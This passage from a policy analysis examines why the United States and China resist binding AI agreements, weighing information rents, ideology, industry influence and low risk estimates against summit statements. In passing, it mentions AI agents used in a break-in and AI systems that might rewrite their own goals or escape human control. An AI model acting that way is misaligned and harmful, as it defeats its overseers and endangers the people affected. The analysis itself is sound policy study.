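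The military understanding has similar gaps. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. One approval at the start of a drone campaign could leave thousands of later choices to software, and both governments could still claim that a human had been involved. A rival could hardly check which kind of approval was used, because the evidence would be in command records and software that armed forces keep secret.

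Some analysts think the two countries could not have achieved much more. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

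### Why Washington resists limits

Trump gave his most direct explanation after the September summit. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in remarks that CBS News published.

These remarks describe two different rents, the part of its capability that a country gives up by slowing down and the knowledge it gives away by opening up. The remark about opening up is the closest a head of government has come in the public record to defending an information rent. But Trump made it while expressing a general wish to keep ahead of China, and he did not say which secrets he meant.

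He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, well above the roughly half a year that most measurements suggest. He may believe this figure, or he may be exaggerating, since a leader that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate.

In a CNBC interview quoted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead", but that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. A leading state would sort proposals in roughly this way under the participation condition, accepting those that don't affect its lead and refusing the rest.

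He also argued on security grounds, claiming that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is therefore for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Better American models may well help defenders, but his claim about the source of attacks is wrong, judging by the Hugging Face break-in, which involved agents built with American models.

Other American reasons have little to do with China. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September he dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax".

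### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. He called for open and inclusive development.

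An editorial in the state-backed newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Mint, more bluntly accused Amodei of trying to restrain China through technological barriers and preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei's essay gives this reading some support. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies must keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to have room to slow down. American supporters of the idea told Qian that they wanted stricter export controls and firmer action against distillation for the same reason. To Beijing, this looks like a proposal to make development safer for the leader while the follower falls further behind. A follower that expects to catch up has no reason to accept that without compensation.

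Senior Chinese advisers made related objections at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked research institute, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

Both men were open to some restrictions. Gao accepted limits on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, and Gong favoured mandatory incident reporting and common definitions of an AI accident. China's cyberspace regulator has also warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it. These positions are compatible with narrow safety rules, though the Hong Kong speakers were advisers and could not commit their government.

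China also has secrets to protect. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (a model's parameters) and training processes. The argument seems too broad for weights, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. It is more convincing for training methods, unreleased models and military work. A follower's refusal of inspections is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which either state can have too much to lose from them.

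China rejects a slowdown, has proposed no intrusive inspections, and may prefer, as Trump claims, to leave AI where it is. The follower's refusal counts against any account in which only the leader has reason to resist. If American information rents were the only obstacle, China would be offering limits and inspections and the United States would be turning them down. The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the follower is more reluctant than the leader, fits Chinese behaviour better.

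### Rival explanations

Industry influence could explain why the American government avoids even limits that would reveal no information. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home if it chooses, and that it currently prefers to shield them from regulation. Companies have commercial reasons to fight transparency rules, and they have far more money than regulators. The institute cites an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act.

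Regulators therefore depend on information that the companies choose to provide. This information asymmetry within a country may obstruct an agreement even when neither government is hiding anything from the other.

But American companies disagree about slowing AI development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed the concern in a phone call with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to both. The government is also divided over chip policy. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump says he would allow only older chips. Neither protecting the American lead nor serving Nvidia's interests fully explains the government's policy, since Trump is willing to sell China some chips but the government restricted remote access in November.

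*Ideology* explains the refusals that information rents cannot. Neither the Paris statement nor the United Nations panel involved disclosing secrets, yet the Trump administration objected to both as part of a wider hostility to international rules. Chatham House connects this hostility to the American withdrawal from climate agreements and the World Health Organization, where AI secrets played no part. Ideology explains the September agreement less well, unless a direct channel between two governments is exempt from the objection because no international body runs it.

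Distrust slows even modest agreements. The United States and China announced in September that they would sign a memorandum on preventing military accidents. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it was still unfinished in early December and attributes the delay to differing views within the American administration. Rules for keeping ships and aircraft apart reveal very little about AI, so a similar delay over the AI channel does not necessarily mean that either side is guarding special knowledge. Distrust has not stopped the two militaries from talking. Their officers met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters.

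Domestic politics may explain the timing of Trump's change of tone. Between his talk of a hoax in September and his promise of guardrails in November, the Republican Party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections. Voters from both parties had opposed unrestricted growth of data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Some Democrats want much more than guardrails, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump also needed something to announce after a trip with few other results, so domestic politics may not be the full explanation.

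A *low estimate of the danger* is enough on its own to make a leader refuse an agreement. In the earlier example, the unworried leader turns down even an agreement that preserves their full share of the benefits. A president who calls the danger a hoax should do the same. Chatham House says AI remains a peripheral concern for many decision-makers.

This explanation also predicts that severe enough damage would change a government's mind. Chatham House expects binding coordination only when the damage from inaction becomes too great to ignore, and compares AI with nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl disaster and bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Weisiger makes a similar argument about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chatham House also warns that crises often produce rules, but not reliably good ones. Its pessimism is about binding and enforceable agreements, so a voluntary warning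 channel does not refute it.

### Which predictions hold

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leader accepts cheap warnings | The United States agreed to an incident channel | Fits, if the channel comes into use |
| The leader refuses limits | The United States has accepted none | Fits, but so do the rival explanations |
| The leader refuses intrusive checks | Neither country has proposed any to the other | Untested |
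| The leader softens as its lead shrinks | No clear pattern | Not supported |
| The follower favours sharing and equal access | China's proposals call for both | Fits, except for China's own secrets |

The prediction that a leading state becomes more willing to accept agreements as its lead shrinks fits the evidence worst. DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit, and many American officials concluded that China was catching up, but their government then became less willing to sign international texts. In November 2026 Trump offered guardrails while claiming that the United States was ahead by a lot, so by his own account the lead had not shrunk enough to explain the offer.

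Two episodes are too few to settle the matter, and one of them resulted from a change of president. The theory also allows for the opposite reaction, because a state with a smaller lead has less time to respond to cheating. Qian adds that American policy follows perceived threats more than benchmarks. Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, yet Americans have kept describing China as about to catch up, and nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If Qian is right, the measured gap is the wrong variable for this test.

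Officials' private motives are the hardest part to test. An official who fears that inspectors would learn American training methods has no reason to say so in public, and one who wants to protect a company's profits may cite national security instead. Historians could show what Nixon and Kissinger wanted from the SALT arms talks only after the archives opened.

Some future choices could still help show why governments resist agreements. If China offered a limit that inspectors could check with power meters alone and the United States refused, that would suggest the reason was the value of the lead itself, or one of the rival explanations, rather than protecting secrets. If the American government accepted a cap but rejected every method of checking it that exposed training records, information rents would look much more important. The exchange on testing that Bessent described is the closest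 to a trial so far, because it involves both governments sharing some knowledge without limiting their capabilities.
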